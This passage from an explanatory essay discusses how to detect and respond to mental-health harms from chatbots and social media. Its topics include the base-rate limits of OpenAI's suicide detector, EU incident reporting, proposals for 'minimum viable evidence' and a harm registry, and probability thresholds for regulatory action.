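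The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI compares its detector to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 users are planning suicide and the detector catches eight of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, that adds seven people. The reported rate would then be 0.15%, and nearly half the cases would be false. OpenAI adds that future figures may not be comparable, because it keeps changing its methods.

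The counts could become a useful warning if OpenAI kept one version of the detector fixed and reported results for users randomly assigned to different models. A higher rate of suicidal planning on one model would then be evidence about the model rather than the population. Since then, OpenAI has mostly published evidence about its models' replies. It reported, for example, that a feature supplying context from earlier conversations improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant. That is encouraging, but nobody outside the company can tell how many users the feature kept from harm.

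Finding a dangerous conversation doesn't help the user unless someone responds in time. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that it now has AI models review millions of conversations for problems, including some that users don't notice. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny human team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

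### Incident reporting in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths and serious harm to health to which a model contributed directly or indirectly. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives signatories ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to physical or mental health. They report an incident if there is a reasonable likelihood that the model was responsible, even if they haven't established that it was.

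Its main weakness is that the company decides what looks likely, and a company that isn't searching for distress will find few incidents. To limit this, the code tells companies to check outside sources such as news reports and to make reporting easy for users. But the reports go to officials, so independent researchers can't use them to calculate statistics such as a reporting odds ratio.

Incident reports also can't reveal a small harm to a very large number of people. If a chatbot made 100 million users 0.1 standard deviations lonelier, no user would have an incident to report.

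### Minimum viable evidence

Amy Orben, who co-leads the British trial of social media limits in schools, and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University want governments to act on warnings sooner. Their 2025 paper in *Science*, *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argues that technology changes faster than researchers can study it. It also argues that companies provide too little money and data for safety research, and then cite the lack of causal evidence as a reason not to regulate them.

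Orben and Matias first propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", the amount of evidence required before researchers start testing remedies. Orben says that designers now often have to show that a product causes harm before anyone lets them test a safer one. She and Matias would study the harm and test remedies at the same time, since a successful remedy is also evidence about the cause. According to a University of Cambridge summary, panels of experts or affected people would set the standard, and they would lower it for a company that obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests.

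That last rule gives companies a good reason to cooperate. Obstruction is weak evidence that a product is harmful, because a company may hide research to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. But Meta's handling of Project Mercury shows why outsiders shouldn't have to accept missing evidence as a sign of safety.

The second proposal is a public registry of suspected harms. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how it might work. People would report severe problems, and the registry would rank them by how bad they would be if the reports were true. Entries would move up, down or off the list as new evidence came in. Researchers could use the list to decide what to study, and companies could start on safer designs before regulators required them.

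A registry could also cause a panic. A frightening entry would attract news coverage, which would prompt more reports and push the entry higher, as in the companion app example. The registry should publish when each event happened and when it was reported, and announce the removal of claims as prominently as their addition.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that overly strict rules can deprive users of a product's benefits, while inaction can let harms continue. Among lonely girls, more said Instagram helped than said it made things worse, and some people in crisis may tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. The risk of losing such benefits is a strong objection to banning products on minimum evidence, but a much weaker objection to testing remedies, which is what Orben and Matias mainly propose.

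According to *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a former US surgeon general called for companies to prove that social media is safe. Nobody can prove that a product is completely safe. If a trial of 1,000 people produces no severe crises, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people. A regulator could reasonably demand evidence that harm is below a stated level, but it has to choose the level first.

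### Matching the response to the signal

The earlier rule for deciding on a ban, p > C / (B + C), also works for smaller steps. In the rule, p is the probability that the harm is real, B is the benefit of responding if it is, and C is the loss from responding if it is not. The ratios below are only illustrations.

| Response | Benefit if the harm is real, compared with cost if it isn't | Probability needed |
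|---|---|---|
| Investigate: audit the product, preserve data, survey users | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| Test a remedy on a random group of users | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| Restrict the product for everyone | 1 to 1 | 50% |

An alarm from the monitor described above, with a 30% chance of being true, would justify an investigation and a test but not a restriction. If the second, independent check confirmed it, the probability would rise to about 77%, and a restriction would be reasonable too. The thresholds should vary by case. Going back to last week's ChatGPT model disrupts users very little, so it needs a much weaker signal than closing a service that people depend on. Restrictions should also expire unless new evidence supports them, because a regulator acting at 77% will be wrong almost a quarter of the time.

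In March 2025, after a trial with MIT found that the heaviest ChatGPT users ended up lonelier and more dependent, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Some employees thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Their doubts were reasonable, since the finding was only a correlation, but a reminder takes a user only a few seconds. OpenAI could have shown it to a random half of its heaviest users and found out within weeks whether they spent less time chatting and felt less dependent than the other half. The company added break reminders later that year, after reports of severe effects on some users.
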